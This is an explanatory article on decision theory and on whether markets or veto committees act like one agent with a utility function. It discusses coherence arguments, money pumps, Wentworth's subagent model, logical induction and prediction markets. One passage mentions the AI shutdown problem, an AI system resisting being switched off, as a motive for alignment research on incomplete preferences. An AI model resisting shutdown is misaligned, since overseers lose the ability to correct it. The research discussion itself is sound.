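# Whether markets and other groups of optimizing agents behave like a single agent with a utility function

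## Utility functions, exploitation and the origin of the question

An aggregate is a group of agents that accepts or refuses offers as a whole, so outsiders can deal with it as one system. Markets, committees, households and firms are examples. Economists have long asked whether an aggregate behaves like a single rational agent, with one set of goals that accounts for every offer it accepts or refuses. More recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers took up a version of the question because they wanted to know what structure to expect inside any system that competition or training has made hard to exploit.

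Their version came from a puzzle about financial markets. Stating the puzzle requires some definitions from decision theory, the formal study of choice. Two goods, such as peppers and mushrooms, are enough to illustrate all of them.

### Preferences and utility functions

A system prefers outcome A to outcome B if it would trade B for A and then refuse to trade back. For example, someone who trades a mushroom for a pepper and refuses the reverse trade prefers the pepper. This definition depends only on behaviour, so it applies to markets and machines as well as people.

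Preferences are complete if they rank every pair of outcomes, with ties allowed. A shopper has complete preferences if, for any two baskets of peppers and mushrooms, she either likes one better or likes them equally. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs unranked. In *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019) distinguishes a tie from an unranked pair by what the system does. An indifferent system will switch back and forth between a pepper and a mushroom as long as switching costs nothing, while a system that leaves the pair unranked keeps whichever it already has.

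Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means also preferring A to C. For example, a shopper who prefers two peppers to one pepper, and one pepper to one mushroom, should also prefer two peppers to one mushroom.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number such that the system always chooses the available outcome with the highest number. If a pepper is worth two points and a mushroom one, the system chooses three peppers (6 points) over five mushrooms (5 points). When the list of outcomes is finite, a system has a utility function exactly when its preferences are complete and transitive. A utility function guarantees both properties because any two numbers can be compared and "greater than" is transitive. Conversely, if preferences are complete and transitive, we can construct a utility function by sorting the outcomes into sets of ties, ordering the sets from worst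 to best, and numbering them in that order. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all would not change any choice.

The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On the same points, a fair coin flip between four peppers and nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, so it is preferred to three mushrooms but not to five. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a system chooses as if it maximized expected utility whenever its preferences over gambles are complete, transitive, independent and continuous. Independence means that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, with the same probability, does not reverse their order. Continuity means roughly that no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

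The sizes of the gaps between the numbers now matter, but the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten wouldn't change anything she would do. We therefore can't build a group's utility function simply by adding up those of its members, because the total depends on the scale we pick for each person.

### Money pumps and missed gains

Suppose a trader will give two mushrooms for a pepper, and a pepper for one mushroom. If he has two mushrooms, an outsider can make both trades in turn and leave him with one. His preferences are circular, since he prefers one pepper to two mushrooms, one mushroom to one pepper, and two mushrooms to one. A money pump is a series of trades like this, where a system accepts each trade but ends up with strictly less than it had. A system is weakly efficient if no money pump works on it.

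A second trader, who has one mushroom, is offered the reverse trades: first a pepper for her mushroom, then two mushrooms for the pepper. She is unwilling to make either trade, so she still has one mushroom when she could have had two. Nobody could take anything from her, but she has missed a sure gain, which is an improvement by her own standards that some series of choices would certainly have produced. A system is strongly efficient if no pump works on it and it never passes up a sure gain.

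Her behaviour follows from a simple rule of accepting a trade only if neither of her stocks falls. A trader who follows this rule is safe from pumps, since her stocks can never go down. But no utility function matches her behaviour, because she refuses both trades, and any number assigned to one pepper would make her accept one of them. If the number were higher than the number for one mushroom, she would accept the first trade. If it were the same or lower, it would be below the number for two mushrooms, which she prefers to one, and she would accept the second.

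Treating the unranked pairs as ties does not help, because the pepper would then tie with both one mushroom and two, which would force one mushroom to tie with two. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) call preferences "strongly incomplete" when one option is unranked against both a better and a worse one. They also show that over a finite list of outcomes, preferences with neither this pattern nor a circle fit a utility function.

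A utility function does not by itself guarantee that a system takes every sure gain. A trader who values a mushroom at one point and a pepper at half a point will refuse the first trade too if he judges each offer alone, so he never gets to the second. He needs to know that the second offer is coming and plan for it. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about their own model, where the right quantity to compare may be an option's value given the later trades it makes possible. Strong efficiency therefore requires foresight as well as a ranking. Whether the ranking must be complete is disputed.

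A group can miss possible gains between its members as well as gains over time. An arrangement is Pareto-efficient if no available change would make one member better off without making another worse off. If Alice likes only peppers and holds a mushroom, while Bob likes only mushrooms and holds a pepper, their arrangement is not Pareto-efficient, because a swap would help both. Pareto efficiency helps define what counts as an improvement by a system's own standards when its members have different tastes. Wentworth and Lorell count a change as an improvement for the group if every member likes the result at least as much as before, which doesn't require a common scale for adding Alice's points to Bob's.

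### From wasting nothing to maximizing something

Coherence arguments connect these definitions. According to *Why Subagents?*, the theorems behind them show that a system's behaviour maximizes some utility function unless the system throws away resources or can be exploited. The theorems differ in details such as whether they cover gambles and whether they allow a system to ignore an offer. The two mushroom traders illustrate the intuition. The risk of being pumped is a reason to have transitive preferences, and the missed gain looks like a reason to have complete ones. A utility function follows from having both properties.

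In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, sets out and attacks the version of the argument that matters to AI researchers. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The first premise is that certain theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that they will act as expected utility maximizers.

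This reasoning is not specific to machines, and financial markets look like an excellent place to apply it. If gold is cheaper on one exchange than on another, traders buy it on the first and sell it on the second until the difference has almost disappeared, so easy money pumps do not last. A market seems to waste nothing, so by the coherence argument it should be maximizing something. Wentworth says he was first drawn to the subject by wondering what the utility function of the world's financial markets is. He reasoned that if markets had one, identifying it would be central to understanding them.

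The inference has a gap at the words "wastes nothing". Outsiders cannot easily extract money from markets, which is weak efficiency. This is readily observed, and a good explanation is that a system others can exploit soon loses its resources to them. The coherence argument relies on strong efficiency, which means that the market leaves no gain untaken. It is much less obvious that outside competition would produce this, because a market that misses a gain does not thereby lose wealth to a rival. However, the market's own participants would enjoy the missed gain, so they have every reason to arrange to get it if they can. Much of the later disagreement is about how far they can do so.

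"Efficient" also has a second sense. In finance it usually means that prices already reflect the available information, so an observer cannot predict the market's errors. This is close to what some AI researchers call epistemic efficiency, which is a property of a system's estimates, whereas weak and strong efficiency are properties of its choices.

### How the debate developed

Decades earlier, economists had asked when a model could replace a whole population of consumers with one imagined utility maximizer whose choices match the population's. They call this maximizer a representative agent, and their theorems show that it exists only under restrictive conditions. They were mostly interested in whether total purchases respond to prices and incomes as one person's would, and less concerned with whether a system that resists exploitation must have a utility function.

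Wentworth answered his own question in *Why Subagents?*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on 1 August 2019. He argued that a market of utility-maximizing traders resists exploitation but has no utility function, because the trades it accepts depend on how wealth is spread among the traders. He also argued that any system that avoids circular preferences can be modelled as a committee of utility maximizers in which every member has a veto, and suggested that this model might fit human beings better than a single utility function does. He left uncertainty out of the argument and described extending it to gambles as a wide-open problem.

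He later defended the claim about markets in a public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had often used coherence arguments to predict how advanced AI would behave. The next morning he continued the discussion with Nate Soares of the same institute. When Soares published an account on 25 March 2023, he described both conversations as more than a year old, so they took place no later than March 2022.

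That account is a stylized dialogue. Soares merged the two conversations, wrote both parts in his own voice and supplied the numerical examples, although Wentworth told him that it did not misrepresent his views in any important way. In the dialogue, Soares concedes that the absence of money pumps does not guarantee a utility function. But he argues that sufficiently competent market participants would not leave sure gains unclaimed, because they would find some way to share them.

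Neither man took the matter further for a while, but then a proposal about AI safety revived it. Thornley, whose attack on coherence arguments had appeared on 20 February 2023, entered the AI Alignment Awards competition with the idea that incomplete preferences might help with the shutdown problem. The problem is how to design a capable AI system that does not resist when people switch it off. If Soares was right, a system with incomplete preferences would have an incentive to complete them, which would undermine the proposal. Wentworth writes that this made him "a lot more interested" in working the argument out.

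He and Lorell published the result, *Why Not Subagents?*, on 22 June 2023. *Why Not Subagents?* opens by quoting the first lines of the 2019 post and declaring them wrong. The old model let members of a group trade goods but not sign contracts, and they now claim that contracts would complete the group's preferences. The alternative title, for economists, is "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

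Wentworth and Lorell withdrew only the conclusion that a group of members with vetoes has no reason to change. They kept the observation that such a group can be safe from money pumps while having no utility function. They presented the new argument as an intuitive sketch for others to make rigorous, and they listed conditions under which it might fail, such as members disagreeing about which offers are likely to come, or bargaining breaking down. They also noted that most economists think most real markets have no representative agent. If that is so, somebody should be able to earn money by arranging the missing contracts, a tension they left unresolved.

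Some of the positions that have come out of this history are compatible. Wentworth originally held that a market can be weakly efficient without having a utility function, and that the same is true of many other systems. Soares, and Wentworth and Lorell in 2023, hold that competent participants will bargain or contract until the aggregate acts as one agent. Thornley holds that a system can avoid dominated strategies while its preferences remain incomplete, so avoiding waste shows less about a system's preferences than either side supposed. Economists who study representative agents say that one may treat a market as a single consumer under particular conditions on tastes, incomes or transfers. Some philosophers of group agency count an organization as an agent if it forms judgments and acts on them consistently, whether or not it has one utility function.

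## The case that a market is efficient but has no utility function

Wentworth's 2019 argument starts from a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose two people share a pizza and must both agree to any change in the toppings. One cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. If they have a plain cheese pizza, they will agree to add either topping, since one of them gains and the other doesn't mind. If they have pepperoni, they will agree to add mushrooms as well. But they will never swap one topping for the other, because the person who would lose their preferred topping will refuse.

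An outsider who could not see the two members would see only that the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. Wentworth argues that there may be no hidden preference for one topping that further questions would reveal. The committee really does prefer to stay where it is, and assigning a single number to each pizza cannot express that preference.

The committee is still safe from money pumps, because it accepts a change only if at least one member gains and nobody loses. A money pump would have to bring the committee back to an earlier pizza, and any member who had gained since then would veto the return.

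When more than one change would survive the members' vetoes, the vetoes don't determine which one the committee makes. If the committee has a plain pizza and a waiter offers one free topping, either pepperoni or mushrooms would pass. When a reader raised this case, Wentworth agreed that the members' preferences leave the choice open and said it depends on the system's internal structure, such as which member speaks first. Open choices like this are important in markets.

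### Which systems behave like a committee

Wentworth claims more generally that any system without circular preferences can be represented as a committee whose members each have a veto. This is true whenever the number of possible states is finite.

To see why, we can list the states and draw an arrow from each one to every state that the system prefers to it. Because the arrows never form a circle, we can write the states in a column so that every arrow points upwards. Usually we can do this in several ways. If the system leaves A and B unranked, for example, one column can have A above B and another B above A. Each possible column represents one member of the committee, who approves a change only if it moves up that column. If the system prefers B to A, then B is higher in every column and all the members approve the change from A to B. If the system leaves the pair unranked, at least one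 member will veto the change from A to B, and at least one will veto the change from B to A.

Most of these members are redundant. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed to represent them. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller first studied it in 1941. Complete preferences have an order dimension of one, because a single utility function represents them. The preferences in the shared pizza example have an order dimension of two.

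A third topping, say onions, requires a third member. Consider an eater who always welcomes an extra topping but never trades one topping away, even for two others. She will not give up pepperoni for mushrooms and onions, so some member must rank pepperoni alone above that pair. Likewise, some member must rank mushrooms alone above pepperoni and onions. These must be different members. Every member must welcome an extra topping, so a single member with both rankings would put pepperoni above mushrooms with onions, that pair above mushrooms alone, mushrooms alone above pepperoni with onions, and that pair above pepperoni alone. He would then rank pepperoni above itself, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to onions, so the committee needs three members, and each new topping adds another.

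With infinitely many states, the committee may need infinitely many members. Even for finite lists, the smallest number of members needed can be hard to find. A computer can check fairly quickly whether two members are enough, but checking whether three are enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every long list.

Avoiding circles is a demanding requirement, as Wentworth pointed out to a reader who worried that a model this flexible could fit any behaviour and would therefore be uninformative. If someone decided between every pair of ten outcomes by tossing a coin, the chance that her preferences would contain no circle is about one in ten million.

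The result is only about behaviour, though, so a system that acts like a committee need not have parts that vote. Wentworth conjectured that systems that evolve will usually have such parts, because a random change to a committee tends to produce another committee, whereas a random change to some other design would probably introduce circular preferences. This is a reasonable guess, but the representation result does not establish it, and he acknowledged that someone would have to look for the parts in real systems, such as bacteria or trained neural networks.

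### Adding gambles

So far the outcomes have all been certain. Economists had already solved an important case of the extension to gambles that Wentworth left open. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept the other assumptions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and dropped completeness. They obtained a set of utility functions, U, in place of a single one:

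p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Here p and q are gambles, p ≽ q means that the system likes p at least as much as q, and E_p[u] is the expected utility of p under the utility function u. Leonetti (2022) observes in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* that we can read this as unanimity among a family of complete preferences. This is the same structure as the committee, extended to gambles.

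For example, suppose each member of the pizza committee gets a utility of 1 if the pizza has their topping and 0 otherwise. A waiter offers to replace their plain pizza with a pepperoni or mushroom pizza, chosen by a coin flip. Each member's expected utility rises from 0 to 0.5, so both accept. If they already have pepperoni, the same coin flip would cut the pepperoni lover's expected utility from 1 to 0.5, so he vetoes it.

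Dubra and colleagues proved the theorem for prizes that form a compact metric space, such as any finite list of prizes or every sum of money from zero to a million dollars. They also showed that the set of utility functions is unique, except for changes that don't affect any decision. For instance, we can rescale a member's utilities, or add a member whose utility is a weighted average of the others', since the new member would never veto anything the others all accept.

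They left open whether the theorem also holds for gambles with finitely many possible results when the prizes can be anything. Leonetti showed that it does if the prizes can be put in a list, even an infinite one. If there are too many prizes to list, as there are too many points on a line, some incomplete preferences satisfy all the assumptions but can't be represented by any set of utility functions. The committee model therefore covers most cases of practical interest, but not every mathematical possibility.

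The theorem does not fully settle Wentworth's conjecture that any system that nobody can exploit must act like a committee of utility maximizers, each with its own beliefs. Dubra and colleagues assume that the system's preferences over gambles satisfy independence and continuity, and they take the probabilities as given. A set of utility functions also doesn't have to describe several agents. It could describe one person who is unsure what her tastes will be, an interpretation Leonetti also mentions.

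### Why an outsider cannot drain a market

A market differs slightly from the pizza committee. Bob can't stop Alice from buying mushrooms, but he has no reason to, because he cares only about his own holdings. The power that matters is each trader's ability to refuse any trade involving her own goods. In Wentworth's model, the market accepts an outsider's offer if the traders can divide it among themselves, trading internally if necessary, so that nobody ends up worse off.

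Markets are therefore weakly efficient if every trader wants more of every good, traders' tastes do not change, and they start from a Pareto-efficient arrangement, in which no trade could make one trader better off without making another worse off.

No series of offers from an outsider can leave the market with fewer peppers than it started with and no more mushrooms. Suppose one did. Each trader would be at least as well off as she was at the start, because she refused anything that would have hurt her. If we then gave the missing goods to Alice, the market would have its original totals, Alice would be better off than she was at the start, and nobody would be worse off. The traders could have reached this arrangement at the start by swapping goods among themselves, which contradicts our assumption that no such improvement was left.

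The assumption about the starting point is essential. Suppose Alice has two mushrooms but likes only peppers, while Bob has two peppers but likes only mushrooms. An outsider can give Alice one pepper for her two mushrooms, then give Bob one of those mushrooms for his two peppers. Alice and Bob are both happier, and the outsider has gained a pepper and a mushroom at the market's expense. Once the participants have made such trades among themselves, an outsider has nothing left to take.

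The proof doesn't rule out profits for outsiders. If mushrooms are worth five peppers each elsewhere, an outsider profits by buying them from this market for three, but the market also benefits from the trade.

### How the same holdings can lead to different answers

The market's answers can still depend on its history. Suppose Alice and Bob have these utility functions, where ln is the natural logarithm:

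Alice: 2/3 ln(peppers) + 1/3 ln(mushrooms)

Bob: 1/3 ln(peppers) + 2/3 ln(mushrooms)

The logarithm makes each extra pepper worth less than the one before. With these functions, Alice wants two-thirds of her wealth in peppers and one-third in mushrooms whatever the price, and Bob wants the reverse.

Alice starts with 66.7 peppers and 33.3 mushrooms, and Bob starts with 33.3 peppers and 66.7 mushrooms. A mushroom costs one pepper. At this price they both have the mix they want, so they have no reason to trade.

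An outsider then offers 30 peppers for 10 mushrooms. This is three times the market price, and either of them would be glad to accept. If Alice takes the deal, she has more peppers than she wants for her remaining mushrooms, so she buys about 6.8 mushrooms from Bob for 9.8 peppers. If Bob takes the deal, he buys about 8.0 mushrooms from Alice for 12.6 peppers. They end up in different positions, although the market as a whole has the same goods:

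| | At the start | If Alice takes the deal | If Bob takes the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's peppers and mushrooms | 66.7 and 33.3 | 86.9 and 30.1 | 79.3 and 25.3 |
| Bob's peppers and mushrooms | 33.3 and 66.7 | 43.1 and 59.9 | 50.7 and 64.7 |
| Total peppers and mushrooms | 100 and 100 | 130 and 90 | 130 and 90 |
| Price of a mushroom, in peppers | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.57 |
| Alice's share of total wealth | 50% | 50.2% | 43.9% |

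Next, the outsider offers 1.5 peppers for one mushroom. If Alice took the earlier deal, a mushroom is worth 1.44 peppers to each trader, so the market accepts. If Bob took the earlier deal, a mushroom is worth 1.57 peppers to each trader, so the market refuses, however the offer might be divided between them.

No utility function over the market's total holdings can explain both answers. It would have to assign 131.5 peppers and 89 mushrooms a higher utility than 130 peppers and 90 mushrooms to explain the acceptance, but no higher a utility to explain the refusal.

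We can see exactly how wealth enters. Let P be the total number of peppers, M the total number of mushrooms, and a Alice's share of the wealth. Alice spends a third of her wealth on mushrooms and Bob spends two-thirds of his, so together they spend (2 − a)/3 of all the wealth on mushrooms and (1 + a)/3 on peppers. The value of all the mushrooms must be in the same ratio to the value of all the peppers, which gives:

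price of a mushroom = (P/M) × (2 − a)/(1 + a).

With 130 peppers and 90 mushrooms, the price would be 0.72 if Alice owned nearly everything and 2.89 if Bob did. Predicting how the market would respond to an offer therefore requires knowing how wealth is divided between them, as well as the totals and both traders' tastes.

But the outsider cannot turn this into a money pump. Alice is better off if she took the first deal, and Bob is better off if he did, so whichever outcome they are in, one of them would refuse to switch to the other outcome. Wentworth argues more broadly that competition puts agents with circular preferences at a disadvantage, but does not do so in the same way to agents whose preferences depend on the past.

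Soares's dialogue gives Alice and Bob the same tastes, but its numbers come from an error in a derivative. At his price of 3 peppers per mushroom, Alice should hold 6 peppers for each mushroom and Bob 1.5, but the dialogue reverses these figures. The comments beneath it do not appear to mention this. The error affects the result because the outsider in the dialogue offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, or 2.5 each, which is below the market price. With the correct holdings, the market would refuse this offer whether Alice or Bob was rich. If the outsider offered 60,000 peppers instead, the outcome would again depend on who was rich, since a rich Alice with 20,000 mushrooms would accept and a rich Bob with 20,000 would not.

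Soares also compared markets that started with different distributions of wealth and different total holdings, and he asked for a simple example that did not depend on initial differences. In the example here, the market starts from the same point and receives the same offers in both histories, which differ only in who takes the first deal.

The same thing happens with many other tastes and quantities. In *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies*, Huang, Wang and Wang (2026) studied two traders who exchange two goods through an automated market maker, a program that holds a stock of both goods and sets the price by a formula. Under some technical assumptions, they proved that a single utility function can reproduce the pair's combined trades from every starting point only if the traders have identical tastes and those tastes are homothetic. Tastes are homothetic if,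 at any given price, a person wants goods in the same proportions whether she is rich or poor. Alice and Bob both have homothetic tastes, but their tastes differ from each other.

Huang and colleagues give a reason that matches the pepper example. When traders' tastes differ, two ways of dividing the same total can lead to different prices, but a smooth utility function allows only one price for each total. Their theorem covers only two traders and two goods, so it isn't a general result about financial markets. It does show that ordinary differences in taste can leave a market without a utility function.

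They also show that we can always find a utility function that fits any one resting point of the market. This function is a weighted sum of the traders' utilities, with weights that depend on where the market came to rest. For Alice and Bob, the weights are proportional to their wealth. The weights are almost equal if Alice took the deal, and about 44 to 56 if Bob did. An economist who saw only one of these histories could easily find a utility function to explain it, but that function would give the wrong prediction for how the market responds to the next offer in the other history.

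### Whether to count wealth as part of the outcome

Wentworth calls the distribution of wealth a hidden state, meaning an internal variable that affects the market's choices but does not appear in its total holdings. Any system whose preferences depend on its past can be described as having a hidden state. For example, suppose someone prefers New York to Boston when she comes from Washington, but Boston to New York when she comes from Philadelphia. We can remove the apparent conflict by splitting New York into two states, "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia", and doing the same for Boston. But she cannot move directly from one version of New York to the other, so her preferences leave the two unranked.

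In the dialogue, Soares objects that we should have described the outcomes more fully. He says that a market may reasonably treat a gain for Alice differently from the same gain for Bob, and that its behaviour looks odd only because we added their holdings together. If each outcome specifies who owns what, the market no longer makes different choices between the same outcomes.

This removes the path dependence but does not supply a utility function. The market will not move in either direction between the arrangement that results when Alice takes the first deal and the one that results when Bob does. The same holds if Alice gets one more pepper in the second arrangement, because she would still be worse off there than in the first, and Bob would still be better off. The first arrangement is therefore unranked against both the second and an improved version of it, which is the strongly incomplete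 pattern that no utility function can match.

Wentworth also replied to the suggestion that the line between the outcome and the hidden state is arbitrary. He agreed that we can often observe how wealth is distributed in a market, but he drew the line according to what the system can choose. A market does not currently decide the radius of the moon, but if somebody found a way to change it and offered to do so, traders could accept or refuse. The distribution of wealth is different, because traders will not spontaneously hand wealth to one another, and a market that chose its own distribution would no longer be deciding things by trade. Wealth is also part of the mechanism that produces the market's decisions, and Wentworth thought that giving a system preferences about its own mechanism would create difficult problems of self-reference.

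The reply is convincing for a market where people only swap goods, and only when neither side loses, but less so as a claim about what markets could do in general. Alice and Bob cannot choose a distribution of wealth because each judges every change by its effect on their own holdings and can veto it. If they could agree on side payments before knowing which of them would get the next good offer, they would in effect be choosing how to distribute their wealth.

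## How market prices can be accurate without the market wanting anything

If a share pays $1 when it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, its price is an estimate of the chance of rain. The estimate can be very good even if the market has no utility function. This matters because many people see that market prices are hard to beat and infer that markets maximize something.

### Errors that an observer can predict

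A system is epistemically efficient, relative to an observer, if the observer cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. Yudkowsky explains the idea in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment. A superintelligent machine would not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but we couldn't know in advance that its estimate was 10% too high, because the machine could follow the same reasoning and correct it. His main everyday example is stock prices, which sometimes turn out to be badly wrong, but nobody can reliably predict 10% moves in the share prices of large American companies a month ahead.

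Let X be the true value, P the estimate, and I everything the observer knows, including P. The estimate is efficient relative to the observer if E[X − P | I] = 0, meaning she expects the error to be zero on average.

The definition has to mention an observer because people know different things. A share price of $40 may be efficient relative to someone who reads the newspapers, but not relative to a director who knows that a rival company will offer $60 a share tomorrow. Anyone who already knows how an event turned out can see the error in every inaccurate estimate of it.

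A system is instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer, if she can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it uses. For example, when a strong chess program makes a move that looks foolish to an ordinary player, she should conclude that the move is better than it looks. The definition applies only to systems with goals, since without goals no strategy would be better than another.

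According to Arbital, prices in asset markets do not choose between strategies. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market that would design a nuclear power plant at least as good as any design a person could suggest. Companies do choose strategies, but often badly. When a company dismisses a poor chief executive, its share price may jump at once, because many traders had known for years that he was a mistake but had no way to profit from removing him. Before the dismissal, the share price could therefore have been an accurate estimate of what the company was worth under bad management.

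Soares uses this distinction in his dialogue with Wentworth. He says the claim was only that sufficiently good optimizers are epistemically efficient, not that every epistemically efficient system is an optimizer. This is plausible, because if we could predict an optimizer's errors, we could usually improve its plans. The converse does not follow, since a table of tide times may contain no error that we can predict, yet it has no goals. Soares later grants that this reply was incomplete, since he thinks a market of competent optimizers should also make coherent choices. He bases this view on arguments about bargaining rather than on the accuracy of prices.

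### How trade corrects prices

Suppose a share that pays $1 if it rains costs 50 cents, and a trader has good evidence that the chance of rain is 70%. She expects to make 20 cents on each share, so she buys. Her buying pushes the price up until the remaining profit is no longer worth the risk. This makes the price more accurate, although she only wanted to make money.

Over time, trade also shifts wealth to the traders who are right. They can then place larger bets, so their beliefs have more influence on later prices. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) works out this effect exactly for traders whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Such traders follow the Kelly betting rule. If a trader thinks an event has probability p, and the price m is lower than p, she stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on it.

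Suppose Alice and Bob have $50 each. Alice thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and Bob thinks it has a 20% chance. At a price of 50 cents, Alice stakes (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 60% of her wealth, so she spends $30 on 60 shares. Bob stakes $30 on the opposite outcome. Their bets match, so 50 cents is the market price. If the event happens, Alice has $80 (the $20 she kept plus $60 from her shares), and Bob has the $20 he kept.

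Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the same numbers. A single forecaster who thinks Alice and Bob are equally likely to have the right probability would put the event's probability at ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 50%, which matches the price. After the event happens, her probability that Alice is right rises to (½ × 0.8)/0.5 = 80%, which matches Alice's share of the wealth. If Alice and Bob then bet on another event of the same kind, both the forecaster's estimate and the market price will be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The price rises only because Alice now has a larger share of the money, since neither she nor Bob has changed their mind.

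With any number of traders, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth:

m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is trader i's belief and wᵢ is her share of total wealth. Her share becomes wᵢpᵢ/m if the event happens and wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m) if it doesn't.

This market still has no utility function over its total holdings. Alice's expected utility is 0.8 ln(dollars if the event happens) + 0.2 ln(dollars if it doesn't), and Bob's has the weights reversed. These functions have the same form as the tastes for peppers and mushrooms in the earlier example, so the market's choices are path-dependent for the same reason. But the distribution of wealth also records whose predictions have been right.

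Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly the market can do. They measured a forecaster's error by log loss, which is ln(1/q) for each event, where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 90% costs 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. If L is the market's total loss and Lᵢ is the total loss of trader i, who began with a share wᵢ of the wealth, then:

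L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

After all the bets, trader i's share of the wealth is wᵢ multiplied by e^(L − Lᵢ). This share cannot exceed 1, so the market's total loss L can exceed the trader's total loss Lᵢ by at most ln(1/wᵢ). With 100 traders who start out equally rich, the market's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln(100), or about 4.6, however many events they bet on.

In a simulation, 100 traders started with equal wealth, and each had a fixed belief about the probability of an event, chosen at random between 0 and 1. They bet on the event 150 times, and its true probability was one half. The price closely followed the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened so far. After the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest traders were those with beliefs near two-thirds.

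The guarantee requires at least one good trader. If nobody believes that an event has more than a 10% chance, the price will never rise above 10 cents, however often the event happens. The theorem also assumes that traders stake the full Kelly amount, but many real gamblers stake less to be safe. When the simulated traders staked only a fifth of that amount, wealth moved more slowly, and the price kept fluctuating with recent results instead of settling near the long-run frequency.

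### Building beliefs from an imaginary market

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) used a similar market to define good reasoning about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be equally certain of everything that follows from them, but mathematicians are unsure about conjectures they have not yet proved or refuted.

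"Logical Induction" models a reasoner as a market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. Each day the market sets a price for every share, and these prices are the reasoner's probabilities. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs. The traders are computer programs that see all the prices so far and place orders. The programs must be reasonably fast, meaning that the time they take to work out a day's strategy grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days.

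A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A program that bought one share every day would risk only what it spent before the proof appeared. After that, each share would be worth $1, and the program would gain another 50 cents every day forever. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no reasonably fast trader can exploit it.

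To meet this criterion, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and searches for prices at which the large trader would make almost no profit however the open questions turn out. Such prices might not exist if traders could change their orders abruptly. For example, a share might pay out only if its own price is below 50 cents. If a program buys that share at any price below 50 cents and sells it at any other price, no price will balance its orders. The model therefore requires orders to change smoothly with the price, which guarantees a balancing price between those at which the program buys and those at which it sells.

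Many good properties follow from this criterion. The probabilities converge over time and become logically consistent in the limit. If no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. But these guarantees only apply in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

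Garrabrant and colleagues caution that a logical inductor is not a decision-making algorithm, meaning that it does not choose which questions to think about. It also has no goals, because nothing in it makes one mathematical truth better than another. Its traders do not need opinions about mathematics. If contracts on a sentence and its negation together cost 90 cents, a trader can buy both and be sure of $1 without knowing what the sentence means.

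In this model, a market that cannot be exploited must have a single consistent set of probabilities, whereas the pizza committee could resist exploitation without having a single utility function. The difference arises because the market must quote one price for each share and cannot refuse to buy or sell at that price. This requirement builds in the completeness that the committee lacked. Suppose Alice and Bob run a joint fund and each can veto any bet. The fund will buy a share for less than 20 cents or sell one for more than 80 cents, and will refuse to trade at any price in between. Nobody can exploit the fund, but no single probability explains its behavior.

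### Laboratory markets

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much a market's performance depends on its traders' intelligence by replacing human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. They gave each buyer a value for the goods and each seller a cost, then measured allocative efficiency, the percentage of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

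When the rules stopped programs from buying above their value or selling below their cost, the markets achieved close to 100% of the possible gains, about as much as markets of human traders. Programs without this restriction did worse because they could make trades that destroyed value. If a buyer values an item at $100 and it costs the seller $60, a trade creates a gain of $40 at any price. If the buyer values it at $60 and it costs the seller $100, a trade destroys $40. The restriction prevents trades of the second kind, and under it buyers with high values tend to win because they can bid higher.

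The market in this experiment came close to maximizing total gains, though neither the market nor any trader was trying to. However, the total is meaningful only because Gode and Sunder expressed every value in money, which let them add the values together. The experiment also didn't test epistemic efficiency, since the traders had no information about the outside world for the price to reflect.

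Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder studied how markets combine traders' information in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988), using an asset whose value depended on which of three states had occurred. They told half the traders that one of the two false states had not occurred, and told the other half that the other false state had not occurred. No trader knew which state had occurred, but any two traders with different clues could have worked it out together.

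For example, suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $1, $2 or $6, and its true value is $2. Traders who know only that it is not worth $1 will expect it to be worth $4 on average, and those who know only that it is not worth $6 will expect $1.50. If each group relied only on its own information, the first would keep buying at prices well above $2. If the price reflects both groups' information, it will be $2.

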